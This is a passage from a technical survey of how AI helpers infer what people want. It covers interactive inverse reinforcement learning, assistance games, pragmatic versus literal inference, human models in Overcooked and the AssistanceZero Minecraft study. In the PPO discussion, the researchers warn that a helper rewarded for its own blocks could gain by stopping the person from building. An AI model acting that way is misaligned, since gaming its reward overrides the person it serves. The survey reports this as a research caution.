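2. It picks one of them and adopts the policy that would be best if that one were true.
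3. It observes how the person responds, eliminates the reward functions that don't fit, and repeats.

The helper tries to help based on a guess about the person's reward function, without deliberately experimenting, and the person's response can reveal when the guess is wrong. Over many episodes, the average loss from helping badly shrinks to zero if the person is optimal, breaks ties at random, and has some optimal response that would expose any guess that leads to bad help. The helper may never find the exact reward function, but the candidates that remain all lead to equally good help.

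They tested the idea in a seven-by-seven grid of rooms with a locked door between each pair of neighbouring rooms. The helper can unlock two doors at a time, and its partner pushes a cart through them to collect three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3 points. Only the partner knows where the prizes are. For comparison, a passive helper saw only how the partner responded to one randomly chosen policy.

After a few episodes, the interactive helper lost significantly fewer points than the passive one. The same was true in randomly generated environments with 200 states. In a harder version, the partner was Boltzmann-rational, with a β that the helper didn't know, and the helper saw only short stretches of behaviour. More observations in the same maze improved the passive helper's estimate, but observations in new mazes improved it much more. The partners were all programs, and the helper inferred a task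 goal (which prizes to collect, and how much each was worth), not the reasons for wanting the prizes.

### A partner with different aims

The maze helper and its partner want the same prizes, but a robot in a real kitchen may have its own tasks, and a car approaching a crossing does not share the pedestrian's destination. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to partners whose aims partly conflict with the learner's.

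One method has two loops. In the inner loop, the learner interacts with its partner and looks for the reward function that would make the partner's moves most probable. In the outer loop, it changes its behaviour to earn more of its own reward, taking the partner's likely reactions into account. This new behaviour changes how the partner acts, which provides new evidence for the inner loop.

In a simulation where a robot and a human navigate around each other, the learner scored −21.1, compared with −20.2 when each side knew both reward functions from the start. The earlier cooperative method, which assumes that both sides want the same thing, scored −54.2. That assumption also hurt the simulated human, whose score fell from about −13 to −38. In a combat game where two units shared a goal, the cooperative method did about as well as the learner.

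Mao and colleagues prove that their procedure converges, but not that it converges to the true reward function. When several reward functions explain the partner's moves, the method breaks the tie by favouring one with small parameters. A learner can therefore work well with its partner while being wrong about what the partner wants.

### What the tests cost the person

A helper's tests can inconvenience the person it is trying to help. Kleine Büning and colleagues account for this in their comparison by including the points the interactive helper loses while it is still learning. But their guarantee concerns the average over an unlimited number of episodes, so a robot could lock the woman out of her dining room every night for a month and still have an excellent long-run average.

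The theory also assumes that the person studies the robot's new policy before each episode and works out the best response. This is extra work for her, and she may prefer to unplug the robot. The most informative environment can also be the least useful one to live in, as the random rooms in the proof show.

A sensible helper would therefore favour tests that barely inconvenience the person and are easy to undo. If it lays out three forks to see whether she puts one back, she loses a few seconds, while locking the door could ruin dinner. The car at the crossing should not test how much the pedestrian values her safety by failing to slow down, because it could hit her.

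### Evidence that is already there

Some evidence takes no extra effort from the woman because she left it behind before the robot arrived. People who have lived somewhere for a while have arranged much of it to suit themselves. If her grandmother's china has survived decades in a busy kitchen without a chip, for example, someone has probably been careful with it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

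In the main example in "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", a simulated person called Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact, even though Alice has been walking around the room. The robot considers reward functions that Alice might have. For each one, it simulates everything she might have done up to now and calculates how likely the room would be to end up as it is. If she didn't care about vases, she might well have broken this one by now, so an intact vase suggests that she does care. The robot combines this inference with her instruction and goes around the vase.

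Shah and colleagues compared this approach with following the instruction literally and with two general rules for avoiding damage, one that penalizes any change to the room and one that penalizes making states impossible to reach.

| Situation | Instruction only | Penalize any change | Penalize unreachable states | Simulate the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase is in the way | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
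| A toy train is running on a track | Breaks it | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Apples are on the trees and in a basket; no instruction | Doesn't harvest | Doesn't harvest | Doesn't harvest | Harvests |
| The train needs a battery; the instruction doesn't mention it | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Delivers a battery |
| A vase is in the robot's way but was never in Alice's | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

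The robot that penalizes any change breaks the train on purpose, because a broken train stays where it is. Only the robot that simulates the past can infer which changes Alice would welcome.

The final row shows the main weakness. Alice would never have gone near that vase, so we can't tell from its survival whether she values it. The same could be true of china on a shelf that nobody can reach. Oddly, the robot does better here when Alice's starting position is unknown, because it then considers routes on which she could have broken the vase. The battery test also has a familiar ambiguity. One of two batteries is gone and the train is running, which could mean that Alice wants the train to run or that she dislikes batteries. The evidence barely distinguishes the two, so the robot infers both.

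The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, and if it assumes far too long, it concludes that she can't care much about apples because she has picked only two. Shah and colleagues used small grid environments and gave the robot a complete account of how they work, along with a hand-written list of features that might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) later replaced some of these inputs with learned components. Their agents could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of it being performed.

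The vase test goes a little beyond the task goal, since keeping the vase intact is part of Alice's wider purpose. But that part is very simple, and Alice was a program.

### Wanting something, or being bad at getting it

All of these methods assume that the person pursues what she wants reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her skill, forgetfulness and bias. A helper sees only the combined result, the policy p(R).

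For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. Suppose the woman always leaves the good china on its shelf. Here are four explanations:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To keep the china safe | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| To see the china smashed | As badly as possible, always choosing what serves her least |
| Nothing | She makes these movements whatever she wants |
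| To make exactly the movements she makes | She takes whichever action scores highest at once |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first explanation isn't simpler than the last three, although most people would choose it because it seems simpler and dismiss the others as absurd. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does that. A few extra lines turn that program into the explanation that she wants nothing, or that she wants to make exactly these movements, so both are about as short as an explanation can be. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, one for the planner and one for the reward.

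The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how the woman falls short of her own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would need to include such details.

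This part of their argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The measure also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But the point about minus signs does not rely on the conjecture. In any language that can express a minus sign briefly, simplicity cannot distinguish a person who wants something from a perfectly perverse person who wants the opposite.

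### Does interaction help?

Interaction, like observation, cannot distinguish a rational planner with reward R from an anti-rational planner with reward −R. The rational planner picks the best action according to R, and the anti-rational planner picks the worst action according to −R, which is the same action. This holds in every environment, so both people will respond identically however the robot changes their surroundings. Asking them what they want doesn't help, because their answers are also actions chosen in this way.

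The robot can rule out only some versions of the explanation that she wants nothing. If her movements are a fixed routine, she should keep walking into the door after the robot locks it. If she goes around by the hall instead, the robot can rule out that routine, but not a more elaborate one that already includes what to do about locked doors. The more elaborate routine can still be described briefly, as doing whatever the sensible explanation predicts in each case without wanting any of it.

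In the maze experiments, Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the partner is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If she were anti-rational instead, their method would infer the opposite of what she wanted, and every new maze would seem to confirm that inference.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines giving a helper unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation, and asks whether it could work out what she wants. The record already contains her response to every test the helper could run, so more interaction would add nothing. Yet the helper still has to decide which of her actions are mistakes. Predicting her more accurately won't settle this, because a perfect prediction includes her mistakes. The helper can't do better than she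 does just by copying her, so it needs to know where she goes wrong.

### Where the missing assumptions come from

People often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. The infants who opened the cabinet took the man's bump against its doors as a failed attempt to put his magazines away, though his movements were also consistent with his enjoying bumping into cabinets.

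A helper therefore has to get such assumptions from somewhere else. One proposal is to treat human biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy, and to work out the planner from what evolution would have favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly amount to reproductive success. A designer can also write the assumptions in directly, for example by using the Boltzmann rule.

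A learning method can separate people's goals from their beliefs if it correctly assumes how they choose. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes two simulated people who want a robot to reach the same corner of a grid but have different beliefs about how the grid works, so they make different choices when asked which of two partial routes they prefer. A learning method recovered the same reward function from both by assuming that people judge a partial route by the rewards along the way plus how promising they believe its end point to be. That belief cancels out when two routes end in the same place, and the method learned faster from such pairs. The result would be less trustworthy for people who judge routes in some other way.

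In practice, the difficult cases are ordinary. Suppose the woman burns the bottom of the rice every Friday. She may forget the pan while she lays the table, or she may like the crust. The robot should turn down the heat if she forgets, but leave the pan alone if she likes the crust.

Interaction can help here. If the robot turns down the heat while she is in the dining room and she does nothing, she may not have noticed. If it does so in front of her and she turns the heat back up, she probably likes the crust. This inference still assumes that people usually get what they want when the choice is simple, in plain view and easy to reverse. But this is a much weaker assumption than supposing that she plans her whole evening well, and the robot can choose the moments when it is most likely to be true.

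## When the person knows the helper is trying to learn

The woman who burns the rice can make the robot's job easier. If she knows it is trying to work out whether she likes the crust, she can wait until it is looking, turn the heat back up and put a large piece of crust on her own plate. She does this partly to inform the robot, and a robot that takes her purpose into account can learn more than it could from someone who thought nobody was watching.

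Researchers model this situation as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a helper share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Neither has any reason to mislead the other, but they still have to make themselves understood.

### One reward for two players

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set of states S, such as the possible positions of plates, people and pans
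- a set of actions for the person and another for the helper
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible values for a hidden parameter θ, such as the number of guests or how much the woman would mind a chipped heirloom
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action a_H, the helper's action a_R and θ, and which both players receive
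- the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

Only the person knows θ. Both players see the state and each other's actions. If the person follows policy π_H and the helper follows π_R, their *joint return* is the total discounted reward they can expect:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ × R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]

The sum runs over the time steps t, and E averages over chance events and starting conditions. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest joint return. Nobody has to add a special reward for teaching or learning, because a demonstration already raises the joint return if spending a few seconds on it gets the woman better help for the rest of the evening.

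The helper also never adopts the person's desires as its own. In an assistance game, the robot wants her to have coffee, but if it adopted the reward function it learned from her in the morning, it would want coffee for itself.

### A person who ignores the helper

The earliest version of this model left out teaching. In their 2006 conference paper *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues assumed that the person is oblivious to the helper. Her goal is a hidden part of the state, and her behaviour is part of the environment. The helper updates its probabilities for her goals with Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the best average result across those goals.

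Twelve people tried this in two simple computer games. In one, they fetched things from a grid of cells separated by doors, which the helper could open. They needed 45% to 49% as many actions as a perfect plan without help, depending on how the helper chose its actions. A helper that knew the goal would have reduced this to 22%. In the other game, people cooked one of seven recipes and needed about 60% as many actions. The recipes shared ingredients, and a person had to put back anything the helper fetched by mistake, so the helper often chose to do nothing.

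These experiments tested task goals that the experimenters had assigned. In earlier informal trials, people who chose their own goals changed their minds halfway through, which the model doesn't allow for.

In a longer 2014 article, also titled *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues analysed how hard it is to compute the best help. The problem is PSPACE-complete even when the environment contains no chance events, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems. But their proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late to help.

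The outlook is much better if the helper only makes harmless offers, such as opening a door, and the person accepts every offer that suits her goal. The helper can then keep a list of the goals that fit her actions so far and offer whatever suits the largest share of them, weighted by probability. Each refusal rules out at least half of that weighted list. If the offer suited at least half, the refusal eliminates those goals. If it suited less than half, then so did whatever she did instead, because the helper had picked the most widely suitable action, and her choice eliminates the goals it doesn't suit. With 1,000 equally likely goals, she will refuse at most nine offers. This is a reason to expect that a helper can often do well without planning far ahead or asking anything, since people who pursue a goal usually reveal it as they go.

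### Why one paperclip can be worth making

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a player who can choose her actions for their effect on the helper. The title was the original name for assistance games. In the paper's simplest example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

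Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes she is working alone would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each, the robot would infer that she likes them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own items and gain 4.1 on the robot's.

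In general, two staples lead to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), while one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, although a person working alone would choose this only at exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this will infer from one of each that she is close to indifferent. This doesn't tell the robot the exact value of θ, but it is enough for the robot to make the right things.

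Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared two simulated demonstrators on 500 random reward functions in a grid. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher took a route designed to show the robot where the other good spots were. The robot used the same ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method in both cases, and it learned more from the teacher on every measure. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would teach a robot this way.

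### The cost of planning together

An assistance game can be solved by planning for an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the helper an action and the person a rule for what to do under each possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordinator needs to track only the current state and the helper's probabilities for θ. The game then becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model for planning when part of the state is hidden.

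This is simpler than planning for two players who each have private observations, but it still takes a lot of computation. If the person has ten actions and there are 20 possible goals, the coordinator has 10²⁰ rules to choose from at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows θ. They could then solve larger games, and the simulated person still taught the robot. But the planner still has to consider every set of probabilities the helper might arrive at later, and Lazarski and Fisac note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) that this is too slow for a robot to do while helping.

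A real kitchen also has no coordinator. The best pair of policies may use a code in which one paperclip means "nearly indifferent", but the woman has never agreed to that code and can't be programmed to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem for future work.

### A belief that cannot rise above 0.4

Lazarski and Fisac found a class of games in which the players can work out a code without agreeing on it first. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two of the blocks are already stacked. The *low shape* needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the *tall shape* needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect block scores −1.

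Consider first a *literal* helper, which treats the person as if she were working alone. If she wants the low shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she needs one block in each place and can start with either, so the literal helper expects her to choose the side half the time. Let b be its prior probability that she wants the low shape. When she puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives:

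P(low | side) = b × 1 / [b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½] = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.25, this is 0.4, so the helper still considers the tall shape more likely and completes it by putting the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, only the tall shape fits, and the helper completes it by adding a block at the side. A person who wants the low shape therefore cannot get it, whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. It arises because the person's only correct move is also correct for someone who wants the other shape. The calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake, so the limit does not come from doubts about her competence. Whenever b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half and the helper builds the tall shape regardless.

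### One round of mutual reasoning

The helper can get past the ceiling by imagining what the person would do if she knew how a literal helper interprets her:

1. Start with a person who works alone and ignores the helper.
2. Work out how a literal helper, which assumes such a person, would respond to each of her actions. Assume that it is Boltzmann-rational, so it sometimes makes mistakes.
3. Work out which action a *pedagogic* person would choose. She expects the literal helper's responses and picks the action that leads to the best result for the two of them.
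4. Build a *pragmatic* helper, which interprets the real person's action as the choice of a pedagogic person.

With b = 0.25 and β = 1 for the imagined literal helper, it responds to a block at the side by adding another at the side 40% of the time. It responds to a block on top by adding one at the side 88% of the time. These percentages give the pedagogic person the following expected scores:

| What she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
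|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now prefers to put the block on top, because that makes her goal obvious, while a block at the side leaves the literal helper unsure and likely to make a mistake. A block at the side therefore signals the low shape. If the pragmatic helper assumes that the person always picks the placement with the higher score, its belief in the low shape rises from 0.25 to 1 when it sees a block at the side, and it completes the low shape.

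The jump is smaller if the helper allows for human error. The same formulas give a belief of 0.55 if the person's β is 2 and 0.86 if β is 5. The method also works only if the imagined literal helper is a little unreliable. If that helper always chose its best response, both of the person's actions would lead to the tall shape, her scores would tie again and the signal would disappear. A designer can choose how unreliable to make the literal helper because it exists only inside the robot's calculation.

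Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for *action-separable* games, assuming fully rational players. These games meet two conditions:

- Each goal has at least one action that a pedagogic person would choose for that goal and no other.
- Signalling is free, so after any of these actions the pair can still score as much as if the helper had known the goal from the start.

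A program can check both conditions quickly, in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. But the conditions are strict. The paperclip game fails them because the person has only three actions to signal a whole range of preferences, and the action that informs the robot can be slightly worse for her. In a household with 661 possible chores, the woman would need at least 661 distinguishable next moves. She can also say what she wants, since a sentence is an action she can choose in order to inform.

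The inferred goal here is a task goal. The evidence is proofs and calculations, and Lazarski and Fisac did not test whether real people put the block on top.

### People who do not teach

A pragmatic helper can go wrong with a person who isn't trying to teach it. Suppose that she wants the tall shape and, without thinking about the robot, puts her block at the side. The pragmatic helper takes this as a signal for the low shape and builds that. If people want the low shape a quarter of the time, as the helper expects, then the pair builds the correct shape this often:

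| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic helper | 100% | 62.5% |
| Literal helper | 75% | 75% |

The literal helper always builds the tall shape, which is right three times out of four. The pragmatic helper does better on average only if more than a third of people teach.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this pattern holds in every game where both players receive the same payoff. A pragmatic helper with a literal person never does better than a literal helper with a pedagogic person. The literal helper is the best possible partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot improve the result. If the person then starts teaching the literal helper, the result cannot get worse, because a pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with that helper as a literal person does. So wrongly assuming that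 people don't teach is safer than wrongly assuming that they do.

They then examined data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online participants moved through a grid towards a known destination. Each of the three tile colours could either be safe or deduct two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own score. The others knew that someone else would watch their route and then try a different grid, and that they would also earn money for that person's score. These teachers often visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles.

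Milli and Dragan gave the recorded routes to a literal and a pragmatic robot and measured how often each inferred the right reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with the teachers, though not significantly. The robots had to infer a limit on how to reach a goal, which is part of the person's wider purpose, though a very simple part. The participants never interacted with a robot, and the teachers thought their pupil was human.

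Part of the explanation is that people differ. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. But when Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still above the literal robot's. Real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways. Giving the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's moves far better, didn't help it infer what they wanted. A model can get better at predicting moves that already make the goal clear while getting worse at predicting ambiguous moves, where the robot most needs accurate predictions.

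Lazarski and Fisac reply that average accuracy is the wrong thing to focus on. They argue that a pragmatic helper, even with an inaccurate model of the person, responds more to what she does and so gives her more control over the outcome. In the block game, this is clearly true for someone who wants the low shape, which she can get from a pragmatic helper but never from a literal one. But Milli and Dragan's theorem still holds, and a person who doesn't know how the helper interprets her may not be able to use that control. The reply is more convincing for a helper that someone uses every day than for a stranger's first attempt, because a regular user can learn where to put her block after seeing the wrong shape once or twice. It needs a test with real people.

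### Learning a code over many evenings

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a person and a helper could develop a good code through practice. Earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, had performed well in tests but came with no proof that they would learn to play optimally.

Their game has T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that the helper can't see, and takes one action. The helper sees the action and responds with one of its own, and then both see a score between 0 and 1. For example, the woman puts out bowls or plates each evening, and the robot decides what to cook. The players' *assistance regret* compares their total score with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

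regret = α × (best total score) − (actual total score)

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both players that bring average regret per round towards zero or below, with α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63). If the best pair would average 0.9 per evening, the players are therefore guaranteed to approach an average of at least 0.57.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. If the woman has only two signals, the robot can use at most two responses, so the players must find the two dishes that would satisfy her on the most evenings. With many signals and dishes, this becomes a well-known hard problem of covering as many cases as possible with a limited number of sets.

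Learning may also be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on total regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), so reducing the bound on average regret to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a codebook that lets the person spell out a new plan through a series of actions, the bound on total regret grows as √T, and 100 times as many rounds are enough.

The guarantee relies on several assumptions:

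- **Preferences don't react to the game.** They can change every round, but not in response to what happened earlier. If the woman doesn't want pasta because the robot made it yesterday, the guarantee no longer applies. If an adversary could choose her preferences in response to past play, then with three preferences and two signals, any pair of learners could be made to fall short of the best fixed pair by at least a sixth of a point per round.
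- **Rounds are short.** Each player chooses one action from a finite list, so the result doesn't cover a long task with a single goal.
- **The helper sees the score.** In a home, this score would have to come from somewhere, such as the person's ratings.
- **The person also follows a learning algorithm.** She works out a joint plan for herself and the helper, carries out her half, and rarely changes it, so that the helper has time to adapt.

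Seeing the score makes the helper's job much easier, because it can learn that soup scores well after bowls without estimating what she wants. The demand on the person may be harder to meet. The result is purely theoretical, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues did not test whether people would choose their actions even roughly as their algorithm requires.

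## The helper's model of the person

To judge whether the woman burnt the rice by accident or because she likes it that way, the robot needs a *human model*, which gives the probability of each action for a person with a given goal. This model supplies the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The robot also needs it for planning, because the effect of the robot's actions depends on what the woman does next.

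A designer can model people by assuming they choose almost rationally, by training a network to imitate recordings of them, or by combining imitation with planning. None of these models will be exactly right, and a wrong model does more damage in cooperation than in competition. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI makes a safe move that should earn it 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the AI makes a move that would earn both players 8 points if its partner replied well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

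### Cooks who have only worked with themselves

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it for 20 points. Game-playing AIs often learn through *self-play*, practising with copies of themselves. An agent trained this way effectively models people as copies of itself.

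For comparison, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network on half of the recordings to predict a person's next move, a method called *behaviour cloning*, and then trained an agent to cook alongside that network. A second network, trained on the other half, served as the simulated partner in the tests.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the simulated partner, they struggled to match an agent that imitated people, while the agent that had practised with the human model did much better. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, although people used both, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept colliding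 with people until the people gave way.

A human model can also make a helper perform worse. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program the imitation network as its human model. When they paired the program with the other network, which behaved slightly differently, the program got stuck in loops.

Sixty people then played online, each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of its rivals in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agents, but its lead was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people work out an agent's habits and adapt to them, which their simulated partner could not do. Everyone knew the goal was to serve soup, so the experiment tested how well an agent fits in with a person's next actions, not whether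 it can infer a goal.

Later agents have done better. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, an agent designed to work with partners who divide up tasks in different ways. The study tested four agents with 25 people, and in the ring-shaped kitchen only CoMeDi beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

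Training an agent with partners who work in different ways does not prepare it for people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. Her partner, an agent trained with a varied group of self-play agents, added onions to her tomatoes anyway, which made worthless mixed soups. Its training partners had all tried to maximize their score. The proposed remedy is to include training partners whose preferences lower their score.

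### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gave the helper many more possible goals. In its Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person and a helper build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Only the person sees the finished design, which appears as a transparent blueprint. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air, so there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with 661 goals in the household tests. Both players score 1 point when either correctly places or breaks a block, and both lose 1 point for each incorrect block. The helper can do some jobs, such as digging the foundation, without knowing much about the design, but it needs to know exactly where decorations go.

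The researchers first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method in which an agent plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The agent easily learned to build a house when it knew the design, but when the design was hidden, PPO produced a helper that built none of the house. The simulated partner took 203 actions to place and break blocks when working with this helper, compared with 200 when working alone.

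Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the reward is too noisy because it depends partly on what the person does, and because even a sensible guess about the design is sometimes wrong and loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing blocks tends to lose points, so the helper learns to do almost nothing. Their best version of PPO, which was rewarded only for its own blocks, built 7% of the house. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the helper could earn more by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

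### Predicting the house and the builder separately

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network receives the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
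- the probability of each action the helper might take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come

The helper uses these outputs in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out possible futures before choosing an action:

1. It picks a promising action for itself.
2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new state of the house and estimates the points earned.
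4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, then uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
5. It updates its estimates for the actions that led there and starts again.

It can't look up the points in step 3, because it doesn't know the design, so it averages over the designs it considers possible:

expected reward = Σ P(θ | history) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

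Here θ is a possible design, and the history includes the action just sampled for the person, since it is also evidence about the design. If the helper fills an empty cell with a block that has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A block that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.8 points on average, while one that is 40% likely to be right loses 0.2. The helper can therefore start on the parts of the house it is sure about and leave the rest.

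In tests with an imitation-based simulated partner and unfamiliar designs, the AssistanceZero helper built 27% of the house. The partner's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the partner alone. The helper did just as well when the researchers switched off the tree search after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game. Predicting the design does not seem to be enough by itself either, because when Laidlaw and colleagues added a design-prediction task to their best version of PPO, the share of the house it built fell from 7% to 3%.

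### Eight models of five people

A helper trained with a simulated partner is useful only if people behave enough like that partner. To compare human models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half alone and half with an experienced player as an assistant. They tested two models that assume near-rational choice, three that imitate the recordings, and three that combine imitation with planning. The combined method, piKL, runs a tree search for high-scoring actions but favours those to which the imitation model assigns higher probability.

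In the table, prediction error is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model assigned to what a person did when building alone. Lower is better. The last two columns show how much of a house each model built by itself.

| Human model | Prediction error | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
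| Near-rational, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of people alone | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation of people with an assistant | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation of both | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Planning plus imitation of people alone | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
| Planning plus imitation of people with an assistant | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| Planning plus imitation of both | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
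| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The near-rational models build far too quickly and predict people badly. With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%, while the PPO model's error of 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000. The PPO model predicts worse than a uniform guess over the 20,000 or so possible actions, which would score about 9.9, because it assigns high probability to efficient actions and people often do something else.

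The imitation models predict single actions best, but they build too slowly. A small mistake puts a model in a situation slightly different from anything in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Adding planning makes the predictions a little worse, but the models then build at close to the speed of real people.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one helper with each of the eight models and tested every helper with all eight. The helpers trained with planning-plus-imitation models generally did best, and those trained with near-rational models did worst. So the model that best predicts a person's next action is not necessarily the best to practise with. A helper also needs a partner that gets as far through the task as a person would, or it gets little practice with the later stages.

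### Sixteen people build a house

For the study with real people, the researchers chose the helper trained with the last model in the table. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this helper, with an experienced human player, and with a second AI helper trained by imitation. The order varied, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had. The imitation-trained helper first learned to predict simulated builders' actions, then to copy the human assistant from the recordings.

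| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero helper | 3.1 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 |

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero helper than alone. The low rating for the imitation-trained helper is weaker evidence against imitation in general, because that helper was trained on only nine recorded sessions of human assistance.

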